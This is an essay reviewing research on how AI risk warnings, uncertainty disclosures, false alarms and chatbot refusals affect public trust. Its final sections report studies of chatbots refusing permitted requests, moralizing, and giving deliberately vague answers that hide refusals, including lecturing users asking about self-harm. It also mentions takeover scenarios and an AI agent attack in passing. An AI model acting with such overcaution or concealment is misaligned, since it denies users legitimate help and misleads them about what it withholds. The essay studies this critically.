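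How people respond to a frightening message seems to depend on whether they think they can avert the danger. *Misinformation lingers in memory*, an article on vaccination, cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Witte and Allen found that frightening messages could change behaviour as long as people believed they could protect themselves. Tannenbaum and colleagues, in a more comprehensive analysis published in 2015, found that such messages were particularly good at changing attitudes, intentions and behaviour under specific circumstances. They also seem to work better when they recommend a one-time action than a repeated one.

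Fear appeals can fail even in favourable conditions. Vaccination is usually a single act that protects the person who chooses it, but when Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children, belief in the false link between vaccines and autism increased. Changing people's attitudes also doesn't guarantee that their behaviour will change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study a frightening flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

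Individuals can do less about superintelligence than about measles. A parent frightened of measles can book a vaccination appointment, but whether writing to a politician about superintelligence helps depends on what millions of other people, a few companies and several governments do. If the health research applies to AI, many people will probably dismiss a warning of extinction that offers no believable remedy, and a warning that comes with a specific law to support will probably work better. This is an inference, since hardly any of the health studies dealt with a danger that individuals can do so little about.

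In an experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either because someone misused it or because it escaped control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

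The fearful article raised people's estimates of the danger most. After reading it, 9% rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also the most likely to support a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt hopeful were less inclined to support a pause, perhaps because they thought the problem was under control.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it most, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that hope works better than fear. People's beliefs about regulation seem to have mattered more. Those who expected it to work were more likely to support it, and the hopeful article encouraged that expectation. This fits the health research fairly well.

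Readers also found the fearful article less credible than the others, even though it left them more convinced of the danger. This result comes about as close as any in these experiments to showing that an alarming message reduces trust, but an article's credibility isn't the same as trust in its author. The result is also fragile. The experiment used only one article of each kind, so something other than fear could have made the difference, and Johanna herself advises caution because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

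The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) gives similar advice about remedies for AI bias. It advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and to explain how people can design AI to reduce bias. The Institute, which researches how to talk about social issues, tested messages about biased AI in three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. The experiments measured public understanding and support for policies and programmes to prevent harm.

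Older research on fear does describe a reaction that would damage trust in the speaker. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that in 1953 Janis and Feshbach identified three defensive responses to anxiety. Some people stop paying attention, some forget the message or play down the threat, and others become aggressive towards the communicator, usually by rejecting the arguments. A campaigner who only counts how many people remain unmoved can't tell these responses apart, but only aggression is likely to make the next warning harder to believe.

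### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Brodeur and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether the messenger matters, in an experiment on AI and the environment that varied both the source and the content of the texts people read. They attributed half of the positive texts and half of the negative texts to a scientist, and the rest to a news outlet. People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered the rating by 28.4 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30.4 when attributed to a news outlet. The positive text raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively. The source clearly affected only one of the many outcomes measured, which was whether people would prefer a fridge with AI.

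Views on regulation changed much less than beliefs about the environment did. On the same kind of scale, support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by 5.4 points after the negative texts. It fell by 4.2 points after the positive texts, but that change could be due to chance. The positive texts had a much larger effect on support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling, which rose by 15.4 points, perhaps because those texts were about saving energy in buildings.

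The messenger may still matter in other cases. Neither a scientist nor a journalist has an obvious interest in exaggerating AI's electricity use, so people had little reason to suspect one more than the other. The September argument was about speakers who stood to gain. In Walster, Aronson and Abrahams' old experiment, a criminal's persuasiveness depended on whether he was arguing for his own benefit, but nobody seems to have run the equivalent with an AI executive. Outsiders can also measure electricity use, unlike the chance of extinction.

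In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI experts, had Americans read various arguments that AI is dangerous. The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, did worst. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did most to raise people's estimates of the danger. AI Impacts called the study a "casual little survey", and it should carry little weight by itself.

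Researchers have had more success with expert opinion when the message was positive. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for AI. Perhaps people believe experts more readily when told that AI can do good than when told that it may kill everyone. They may also, reasonably, find a consensus more persuasive than a range of worried opinions.

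AI experts may have less credibility with the public than other scientists. The survey *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that people thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI science was having unintended consequences. Someone who works on AI and warns about its dangers confirms that belief. Listeners may credit the speaker for admitting the problem or blame the speaker for contributing to it. The survey can't show which, because it measured attitudes to scientists only in general terms.

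### How to test for erosion directly

Several experiments measure trust, but usually trust in the technology. Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) had 862 people in Germany read a news-style article, and those whose article stressed progress trusted AI more than those whose article stressed risk. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) is about trust in chatbots that carry a warning. The team that compared whole articles in May 2024 found that the gloomy one lowered "trust in science" by 0.22 points out of seven, but they asked whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. Someone could choose the second answer and still fully trust the scientist who warned them.

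To test whether a warning erodes trust in the speaker, researchers would have to vary both the speaker and the message. Half the participants could read a text from an AI company's chief executive, and half a text from a university researcher. Within each half, some would read a warning about extinction, and others something neutral by the same person, such as a description of how a chatbot works. People probably trust the executive less to begin with, so researchers would need the neutral text to separate that from the effect of the warning.

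Suppose, using invented figures, that the warning reduces the share of people who trust the executive from 46% to 40%, and the share who trust the researcher from 60% to 59%. Critics of company warnings are claiming this kind of difference, here five points, between the two drops. Detecting it takes a large sample. With 2,000 participants in four equal groups, the 95% margin of error on that difference is almost nine points, so the study would probably miss it. With 8,000 participants, the margin falls to 4.3 points.

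Researchers would need to ask participants separately whether the speaker seems competent, honest and well-meaning, because the marketing theory predicts that the speaker will seem less honest but not necessarily less competent. They should also ask about the technology, regulators, AI safety researchers and specific policies. It would help to ask participants for their views of AI a few weeks earlier, to avoid revealing the study's purpose on the day. The researchers could then check whether only people who already disliked AI became suspicious, as Frewer and colleagues' work on modified food would suggest.

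A single reading would still poorly imitate years of news coverage. A study could send some participants a warning every week for two months, then survey all participants again a month after the last one. Some participants should also read a critic who calls the warning a sales pitch, because people usually hear both outside the laboratory. One reader of AI Impacts' results noticed that adding counterarguments had reversed the effect, so that people ended up less worried.

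Such a study would be expensive but possible. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people, more than the basic version would need, but did not ask them about the speaker.

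## Does a speaker lose trust by admitting risk or by being wrong?

Unlike most experiments on AI warnings, studies on vaccines and official statistics have measured what people think of the speaker. They cover admitting an unwelcome fact and making a forecast that turns out wrong, two situations that AI companies and researchers also face.

### Openness about vaccines

During the Covid-19 pandemic, health authorities had to persuade people to take new vaccines, some of which had rare but serious side effects. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) report preregistered experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read about a hypothetical vaccine. Some read plain facts, sometimes unfavourable ones, such as that the vaccine was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine. Others read vague reassurance,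 such as that it was "sufficiently effective".

The unfavourable facts made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. According to Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, disclosing the bad news reduced willingness barely more than vague reassurance did, so the authorities had little to gain by being evasive.

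In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen explains that people who get vague answers suspect they are being misled. He calls the hesitancy that openness causes "reason-based". If someone refuses a vaccine because of a side effect she has read about, a doctor can discuss it with her, but someone who suspects a cover-up is much harder to answer.

A candid message can therefore lower acceptance of a product while raising trust in the speaker. An AI company that looked only at its sales would miss the gain in trust. But the comparison with health authorities is slightly too favourable to AI companies, because an authority that admits a vaccine's faults is usually talking about another organisation's product, while Anthropic is talking about its own.

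Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared two messages about Covid vaccines in a British trial in April 2021. One was written to persuade. The other set out the benefits, the risks and the quality of the evidence, and addressed likely misunderstandings in advance. According to a summary from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, readers trusted the balanced message no less than the persuasive one, and those who began neutral or hostile trusted it slightly more. AI companies most need the trust of readers like these, because many people are uneasy about AI.

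*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 vaccine-hesitant people, almost 35% of whom said that scientists' and politicians' statements had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of that group felt that key information had been missing, and 91% blamed communication they could not understand. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because people are not always good at identifying the causes of their own doubts.

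Admitting doubt can also reduce trust, if the doubt is unwarranted. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised its public message on vaccines and autism so that it contradicted the scientific consensus. Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna and his colleagues studied the effect on 2,989 American adults. The Bernhard Nocht Institute for Tropical Medicine reports that those who read the revised message trusted the CDC less and were less willing to get vaccinated. Böhm, quoted by LISAvienna, advises explaining how any uncertainty fits into the whole body of research and adding a clear recommendation.

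### Numbers and words

Scientists often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested this fear. In the first experiment, one group read a statistic from an official report, for example that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. A second group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

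On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Average trust in the report's writers was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, respectively. The table combines the results of all four experiments as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within each group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

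| Effect of mentioning uncertainty | As a range | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range barely reduced trust in the source. People who disliked immigration trusted migration statistics less to begin with, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

The researchers then tried it on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers of a story about unemployment. Some saw a rate of 3.9%, some "an estimated 3.9%", and some the estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist was much the same in all three groups. The word "estimated" alone seems too weak for people to notice. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested ranges around Covid statistics on 10,519 people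 and again found perhaps a slight loss of trust in the number and none in its source.

The unemployment finding may not apply to an AI researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe "between 5% and 30%". Statisticians measure current unemployment with a known margin of error, whereas the researcher's range is a forecast, and it is wide mainly because experts disagree. Stedtnitz and her co-authors cite reviews of this research in which people reacted worst to uncertainty caused by disagreement among experts. A range is probably still better than a vague remark that nobody knows, though no one has tested this with extinction estimates.

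### Warnings about chatbots

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, an experiment on chatbots and health, compared the usual short disclaimer with a much more thorough explanation of the risks. Of 500 American adults, 116 saw only the words "AI can make mistakes" beneath sample conversations. The other 384 first worked through a series of cards that each described one risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. Some sets of cards dealt specifically with health, and some also explained how chatbots work, for instance that they generate text by probability.

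Everyone then looked at the same five conversations, about diabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and rated chatbots on 11 statements about trust. Trust averaged 3.13 out of five in the disclaimer group and 2.73 in the card groups (*d* = −0.45). Cards about health lowered trust more than general cards did (*d* = −0.26). The explanations of how chatbots work may also have lowered it slightly, but that result could be due to chance.

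The researchers had also hoped the cards would make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, but confidence averaged 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be chance. Many participants wrote that they would check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

These findings are about trust in the technology. Nobody asked participants what they thought of the people who wrote the cards, or of a company that might display them. If the vaccine results carry over, showing such cards could lower users' trust in a company's chatbot while improving their opinion of the company.

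The fall in trust may have been a correction rather than a harm, because there is some evidence that people had trusted chatbots too much. In the disclaimer group, those who scored lowest on a test of AI knowledge trusted chatbots most and were surest that they knew when to use one. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people. However, the test had only two questions, and better-informed people may also trust chatbots too much or too little.

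A warning can also lower trust in accurate information. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* describes a web search experiment in which a banner about the reputation of sources reduced people's ratings of accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47. Google's own banner saying that results are changing quickly had no effect. A chatbot user who trusts every answer less by the same amount will reject some good advice along with the bad.

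The cards seem to have been more selective than that. They made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions and for managing a condition, but had no clear effect on companionship, where people preferred the chatbot with or without the cards. If the cards had made people dislike chatbots in general, that preference would probably have weakened too. But companionship is not an obviously safe use, and the researchers mention suicides linked to chatbots. The fall in trust looks more like a partial correction than a harm, though the experiment did not test whether anyone got better at telling good answers from bad.

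### Do airlines have the right idea?

Gioino argues from airline marketing that talk of safety makes people think of danger by association. She cites the linguist George Lakoff's observation that a person told not to think of an elephant has to picture one first. Airlines now reserve talk of safety for the briefing before take-off, which many have turned into short films or songs. In her view, Anthropic's talk of catastrophic risk reassures engineers, safety researchers, corporate customers and investors, who would have trusted the company anyway, and leaves everyone else with the impression that all AI companies are bringing about a dystopia.

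The elephant example explains why people think about the danger, but not whom they will blame for it. Petersen's participants, who read about a vaccine's faults in plain terms, ended up trusting the authorities more but wanting the vaccine less. An airline would care about the second result because it needs to fill seats, whether or not passengers admire its honesty. The airline's rule may be good advice for selling a product but not for earning trust.

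Another reason airlines can leave safety out of their advertisements is that public investigators publish reports on crashes and regulators can ground an aircraft, so passengers lose no protection when an advertisement doesn't mention it. AI companies face much less outside investigation and regulation, so a company's silence could leave the public knowing less.

The chatbot experiment supports Gioino on one point. The cards lowered trust in "AI assistants like ChatGPT or similar tools" as a group, so one company's warning could well hurt its rivals. But her main claim is that people associate a danger with the company that names it, and nobody seems to have tested that. Researchers could do so fairly easily by showing half of a sample Anthropic's advertisement with the burning house, then asking everyone how much they trust Anthropic and a competitor that has kept quiet.

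### When a confident statement proves wrong

Admitting uncertainty may help a speaker most later, when the news gets worse. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 British adults an announcement from a government representative about how well a Covid vaccine worked. Half read a version that sounded certain, and half read one that admitted uncertainty. Everyone then received information that conflicted with the announcement. Willingness to get vaccinated (*d* = 0.34) and trust in the government fell more among people who had read the certain version.

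Stedtnitz and her co-authors ran a similar two-stage experiment with 2,165 British adults in December 2020. Some read a single estimate of a hypothetical vaccine's safety or effectiveness, and others read the same estimate with a range. The range did no significant damage at first. In the second stage, new data turned out worse than the estimate but just inside the range, and people who had seen the range kept more of their confidence in the vaccine than those who had seen only the single estimate. The experiment measured confidence in the vaccine and willingness to take it, not trust in the speaker, so Batteux and colleagues' smaller experiment is better evidence about that trust.

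The Cumbrian farmers would have recognised the pattern from the sheep ban that was supposed to last three weeks.

### Crying wolf

In those vaccine experiments, the early message was too optimistic. People who warn about AI are more likely to make the opposite mistake and predict a disaster that doesn't happen. False alarms can make people respond less to later warnings, which researchers call the cry wolf effect. They have studied it most in weather forecasting, where false alarms are common (about three-quarters of American tornado warnings).

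The field evidence is mixed. Between 1986 and 2004, tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths than expected, after allowing for other differences between places. Yet four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states showed little sign of warning fatigue. Residents overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings, and their perception of the local false alarm rate was unrelated to the actual rate.

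Another analysis of tornado warnings found that a county's actual false alarm rate predicted how people responded to a warning, but not how many false alarms they thought they had experienced. It is hard to see how a rate that people don't notice could make them complacent. They may pick up habits from experience without keeping count, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some way that the researchers did not measure. People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado touches down ten miles away, a householder may think the warning was false even though the forecaster considers it correct.

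A laboratory experiment avoids some of these problems. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided, over a series of nights, whether to pay to salt a town's roads. They had a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. The experiment had 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. The researchers found a moderate cry wolf effect, and warnings worked best when they included the probability of freezing.

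Another laboratory experiment helps explain why. Unqualified instructions to take precautions became less effective because they conveyed false certainty, which made them vulnerable to the cry wolf effect, where false alarms reduce trust in later warnings. Giving a probability along with a recommendation kept most of the advantages of each.

Repeated false alarms can damage a small town's trust in its warnings. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a spate of false alarms in Carnation, a Washington State town below a dam. A resident named Becker told the magazine she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, and added, "I just don’t trust it anymore." The mayor used to drive up to the evacuation site each time and wait for people who never came.

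Not all false alarms are received so badly. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness from agencies can limit the scepticism, and other research suggests that people are more forgiving if they understand why a false alarm happened. Failing to warn people can also be worse than a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* gives the example of the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano. No major eruption followed, but later assessments judged the evacuation justified. By contrast, failures to warn people before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism.

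An AI researcher who thinks a disaster is plausible therefore also risks losing trust by keeping quiet. But someone who warns of extinction has no record of past predictions like that of weather forecasters, whose forecasts the public can check every few days.

### The disaster that didn't happen

A warning can look false afterwards if it led people to prevent the harm. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might read "00" as 1900. Engineers warned for much of the 1990s that this could disrupt banks, power stations and hospitals, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and correcting the code. The date passed with few serious failures, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated the danger, or that the computer industry had done so to sell repairs.

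New Year 2000 was likely to be quiet if the computer repairs had worked, and also if the danger had never been serious, so a listener can learn little from the outcome without knowing what people did to prevent a disaster. Suppose she thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance the danger was real, and that repairs would prevent a real disaster 95% of the time. A quiet outcome is then almost as likely if the danger was real as if it wasn't, so it should lower her estimate only to about 49%. If nobody had repaired anything, and a real danger would have caused a disaster 90% of the time, the same outcome should lower her estimate to about 9%.

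The best evidence comes from places where the repairs were late or missing. The sceptics' best argument is that Italy, which started late and spent relatively little, came through about as well as countries that had spent heavily. Defenders of the effort reply that countries like Italy relied less on computers and benefited from corrections that software suppliers had made for everyone. Some uncorrected errors did cause harm. In Sheffield, a date error in a hospital computer led to wrong Down's syndrome risk results for more than 150 pregnant women. People still dispute how much of the spending was necessary.

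### GPT-2

OpenAI's best-known early warning raises the same difficulty. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI released only a small version, citing fears of fake news, spam and impersonation. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Journalists wrote headlines calling the model too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity.

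Larger versions followed in May and August. On 5 November 2019 OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The flood of fake text had not come, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

In August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full-size model, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy. From then on, anyone with the right skills could have misused it, whatever OpenAI did. The lack of visible harm afterwards is fairly good evidence that GPT-2 wasn't very dangerous. It is much weaker evidence that holding the model back prevented anything, though one could argue that the delay gave people time to prepare, as the repairs did before 2000.

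Later models did bring the abuses that OpenAI described in 2019. Since 2024 the company has published reports on accounts it closed for using ChatGPT to produce covert propaganda and run scams. But its warning came several years and several models too early, so someone who remembers only the headline would see it as a false alarm. Nobody appears to have surveyed the public before and after, so we don't know whether the episode reduced trust in OpenAI outside the field.

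### Forecasts with a date

A warning with a date is easier to check, and so easier to prove wrong. In a comment posted on Edge.org in November 2014 and soon deleted, Elon Musk put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. He added, "This is not a case of crying wolf". Ten years passed without an AI catastrophe. The attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents that so disturbed Amodei became public only in 2026.

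Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and Hinton has since conceded that he spoke too broadly. Ten years after the prediction, the BBC still wanted his opinion on whether AI would wipe out humanity. A broadcaster's invitation doesn't measure public trust, but getting the date wrong evidently did not end his standing as an expert.

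In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills humanity by 2030. That November, Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his timeline was now "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. Amodei's report that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer of 2026 may mean that the earlier date was better. Kokotajlo and his colleagues always had a range of dates in mind, but they put a single year in the title. If 2027 is uneventful, readers who remember only the title will probably treat it as a failed prediction, much as Batteux and colleagues' participants treated the confident announcement.

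Speakers who give probabilities face a different problem, because they can look wrong even when their estimate was right. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. The chance of humanity surviving to 2036 is 90% if the true figure is 10%, and 99% if a sceptic is right that it is 1%. Survival would do little to show which figure was right, yet many people would surely take it as proof that Hubinger had raised a false alarm. Fire services partly avoid this problem by using danger ratings, which describe how dry and windy it is and do not predict a fire on a particular day.

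Amodei also put a date on his September 2026 warning. He feared a takeover of the internet that could come between March and September 2027. If the companies slow down and nothing happens, his supporters will say the slowdown worked and his critics will say there was never any danger, as people still do about the Y2K bug. He could make that argument easier to settle by announcing now what he expects the outside evaluators to find inside the companies if he is right. They could check that whether or not a disaster ever came.

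## When does a safety message read as paternalistic?

A speaker can be candid and right about a danger and still put people off by treating them like children, which critics call paternalism. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines paternalism as interfering with people against their will on the ground that they will be better off for it. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are a standard example. John Stuart Mill objected to laws of this kind in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may restrain a competent adult only to prevent harm to others.

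People who call AI safety paternalistic may be making any of three complaints. One is that a message tells them what to think, as when a chatbot adds a moral lecture to its answer. Another is that a measure limits them for their own good, as when a chatbot won't discuss the dose of a medicine with an adult who takes it. The third is that the speaker claims a right to decide for them, as when a company alone chooses which models the public can use.

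Only limiting people's own choices clearly fits Dworkin's definition of paternalism. Listeners can ignore a lecture, and a company that holds back a dangerous model may be protecting bystanders from the people who would use it. But people can resent all three, and psychologists have studied two likely causes of this resentment: language that sounds like an order and procedures that seem unfair.

### Language that sounds like an order

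Reactance is the urge to resist a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. The handbook chapter *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat* explains that he assumed people believe they are free to do certain things, and often want to restore a freedom when something threatens or removes it. A smoker who reads "you must stop" may light a cigarette to prove that he can, dismiss the evidence, or think worse of whoever wrote the leaflet.

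James Dillard and Lijiang Shen found a way to measure reactance, which Brehm had doubted anyone could measure directly, in *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication* (2005). They gave 196 students a message about flossing and 200 a message about drinking, with more controlling wording for some than for others. The students rated how angry they felt and wrote down what they had thought while reading, and the researchers counted the negative thoughts. Treating anger and negative thoughts as parts of a single reaction fitted the data best, and many later studies have measured reactance this way.

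*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. The results, summarised in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), broadly support the theory. People felt a greater threat to their freedom when a message used words such as "must" than when it used words such as "could" or "consider". Those who felt threatened were angrier and more critical, and angry, critical readers were less persuaded, though this last link was weak and the studies varied widely. The number of forceful features in a message didn't predict how strongly people reacted, so a campaigner can't make a speech acceptable just by deleting every "must".

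In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested the wording of a chatbot's advice on 158 Americans. Each participant imagined telling the chatbot about a plan to do something unwise, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure. Some received a blunt instruction, such as "You should not buy a new larger television", and others received a polite suggestion. In a third version, the chatbot blurted out its disapproval and then corrected itself, saying "um" repeatedly. Participants rated the reply on seven-point scales, including how far they agreed that it had threatened their freedom to choose or tried to pressure them.

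| Average rating | Blunt instruction | Polite suggestion | Disapproval, then correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The polite chatbot did best on all three measures, though participants also found it dull. Correcting the disapproval didn't remove the sense of threat, which suggests that people react to a judgement they have seen even if the speaker retracts it. But ratings of threat and anger were well below the middle of the scale even for the blunt chatbot. Some of the polite chatbot's advantage may also have come from the reasons it sometimes gave, such as better health, since the blunt one only gave orders.

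Participants also seemed angrier when the blunt chatbot told them what to do for society's sake, such as watering plants with a can to save water, than when it advised them about their own lives (average anger 2.63 versus 2.26). The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters for AI safety messaging, because people who warn about catastrophe usually ask for sacrifices for the common good.

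Much AI safety messaging doesn't tell the public what to do. When Dario Amodei asks companies to slow down, he isn't telling anyone to stop using a chatbot, so reactance theory gives little reason to expect most listeners to resist. The theory predicts more resistance when a campaigner says that decent people must boycott AI, especially among those who rely on it at work. That prediction is based on health research and research on a chatbot's lifestyle advice, and nobody seems to have tested it on warnings about AI.

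### Decisions that people dislike but accept

People are also more willing to accept an unwelcome decision when they think the process behind it was fair. Researchers call this perceived fairness procedural justice. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the law and their dealings with the police and courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more likely to see those authorities as legitimate, and perceived fairness mattered more than whether they got the result they wanted.

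Tyler argues that most people can't tell whether a judge has reached the right verdict, so they look at how he behaves. If he lets them put their side, which researchers call voice, they can believe that he considered it. If he applies the same rules to everyone, they have less reason to suspect him of favouring the other party. They take respectful treatment as a sign that he regards them as full members of the community. When he explains his reasons, they can judge whether he relied on the facts and was trying to do right by them.

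People seem to find a decision process fairer when they can comment, even if their comments can't change anything. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some students could comment on their work target before the experimenter set it, some could comment only once it was final, and others couldn't comment at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented too late still thought it fairer than those who had no say. Consultation can therefore help people accept a decision, and even sham consultation can do this, at least for a while. One way to give the public a real say about AI is through minipublics, in which citizens study a question and give a judgement.

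Tyler's interviews can't prove that fair treatment causes acceptance, because people who already respect the police may judge the same treatment more favorably. A field trial in Queensland tested this at 60 roadside breath-testing operations. At half of them, chosen at random, officers followed a script for explaining why they were stopping drivers, inviting their views and thanking them. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police. But a similar trial in Scotland found no gain in general trust, and drivers there were less satisfied with their encounter, so following a script meant to convey fairness doesn't always make people feel fairly treated.

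Police and judges have a legal right to make the decisions they explain, but an AI company has no such mandate from the public. Its explanation may make people less angry without persuading them that the company had the right to make the decision.

### Chatbots that refuse and lecture

Most people are more likely to encounter a safety measure when a chatbot refuses a request than when they read an essay by the chatbot's maker. A refusal to discuss the user's own medicine may well be paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, but a refusal to help someone build a bomb isn't, because it protects other people.

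*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how users react to different kinds of refusal. In the study, 480 people made 3,840 ratings of chatbot replies to ambiguous requests, such as one for classic jokes. The researchers told them to imagine either an innocent motive, such as compiling a humour book, or a malicious one, such as finding jokes to turn against a group of people. The chatbot then complied fully, refused flatly, refused with an explanation, suggested something else, or gave general information without the useful details.

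Participants rated flat refusals worst for helpfulness and satisfaction. Explaining the refusal raised ratings somewhat, particularly for openness. Among the alternatives to full compliance, giving general information without the details did best, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. The motives participants were asked to imagine made little difference overall. They liked full compliance best even when they imagined having harmful intentions, so a company can't judge from users' satisfaction whether a refusal was justified.

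Zheng and colleagues defined the popular compromise as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, with no statement that the chatbot is refusing. A user who later realised that the chatbot had withheld something might feel more patronised than one who was plainly refused. In Petersen and colleagues' vaccine experiments, vague reassurance lowered trust in the health authorities. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes such concealed refusals as increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5. A chatbot could instead give the same general information and explain that it was leaving out the details, and why.

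The same researchers also asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on social issues. GPT-4.1 often declined because the text was too long, and occasionally added that the request would not be useful or practical for the user. That addition is paternalistic because the user had asked for the text.

Explaining refusals may stop helping if a chatbot refuses too often. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues had 599 people evaluate 18 interactions with a system that refused never, rarely or often, sometimes with an explanation. The explanations made people more satisfied with rare refusals but not with frequent ones. People even preferred wrong answers to refusals, although they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate. However, the chatbot refused because it lacked reliable information, and users may react differently to a refusal on moral grounds.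 Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work by Pasch in which users gave substantially lower ratings to refusals that appealed to ethics.

When models refuse harmful requests, they now usually give ethical reasons. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 such requests to each of 16 models and classified the 3,200 responses. The models gave ethical reasons for 70% of their refusals, no reason for 23%, and cited their own rules in only 6%. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 new models from these companies did so in 4% or fewer.

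Li and colleagues counted any appeal to harm or illegality as ethical, so the 70% can include refusals that didn't moralize. A refusal that says "This could injure someone" gives a reason, and Tyler's work suggests that people want reasons. Disapproval is also easier to defend when a user asks how to commit a violent crime than when someone asks about suicide or self-harm. About 40% of refusals in the suicide and self-harm group described the request as wrong, whereas clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Someone in distress may then have a request refused for her own good and also be lectured for making it.

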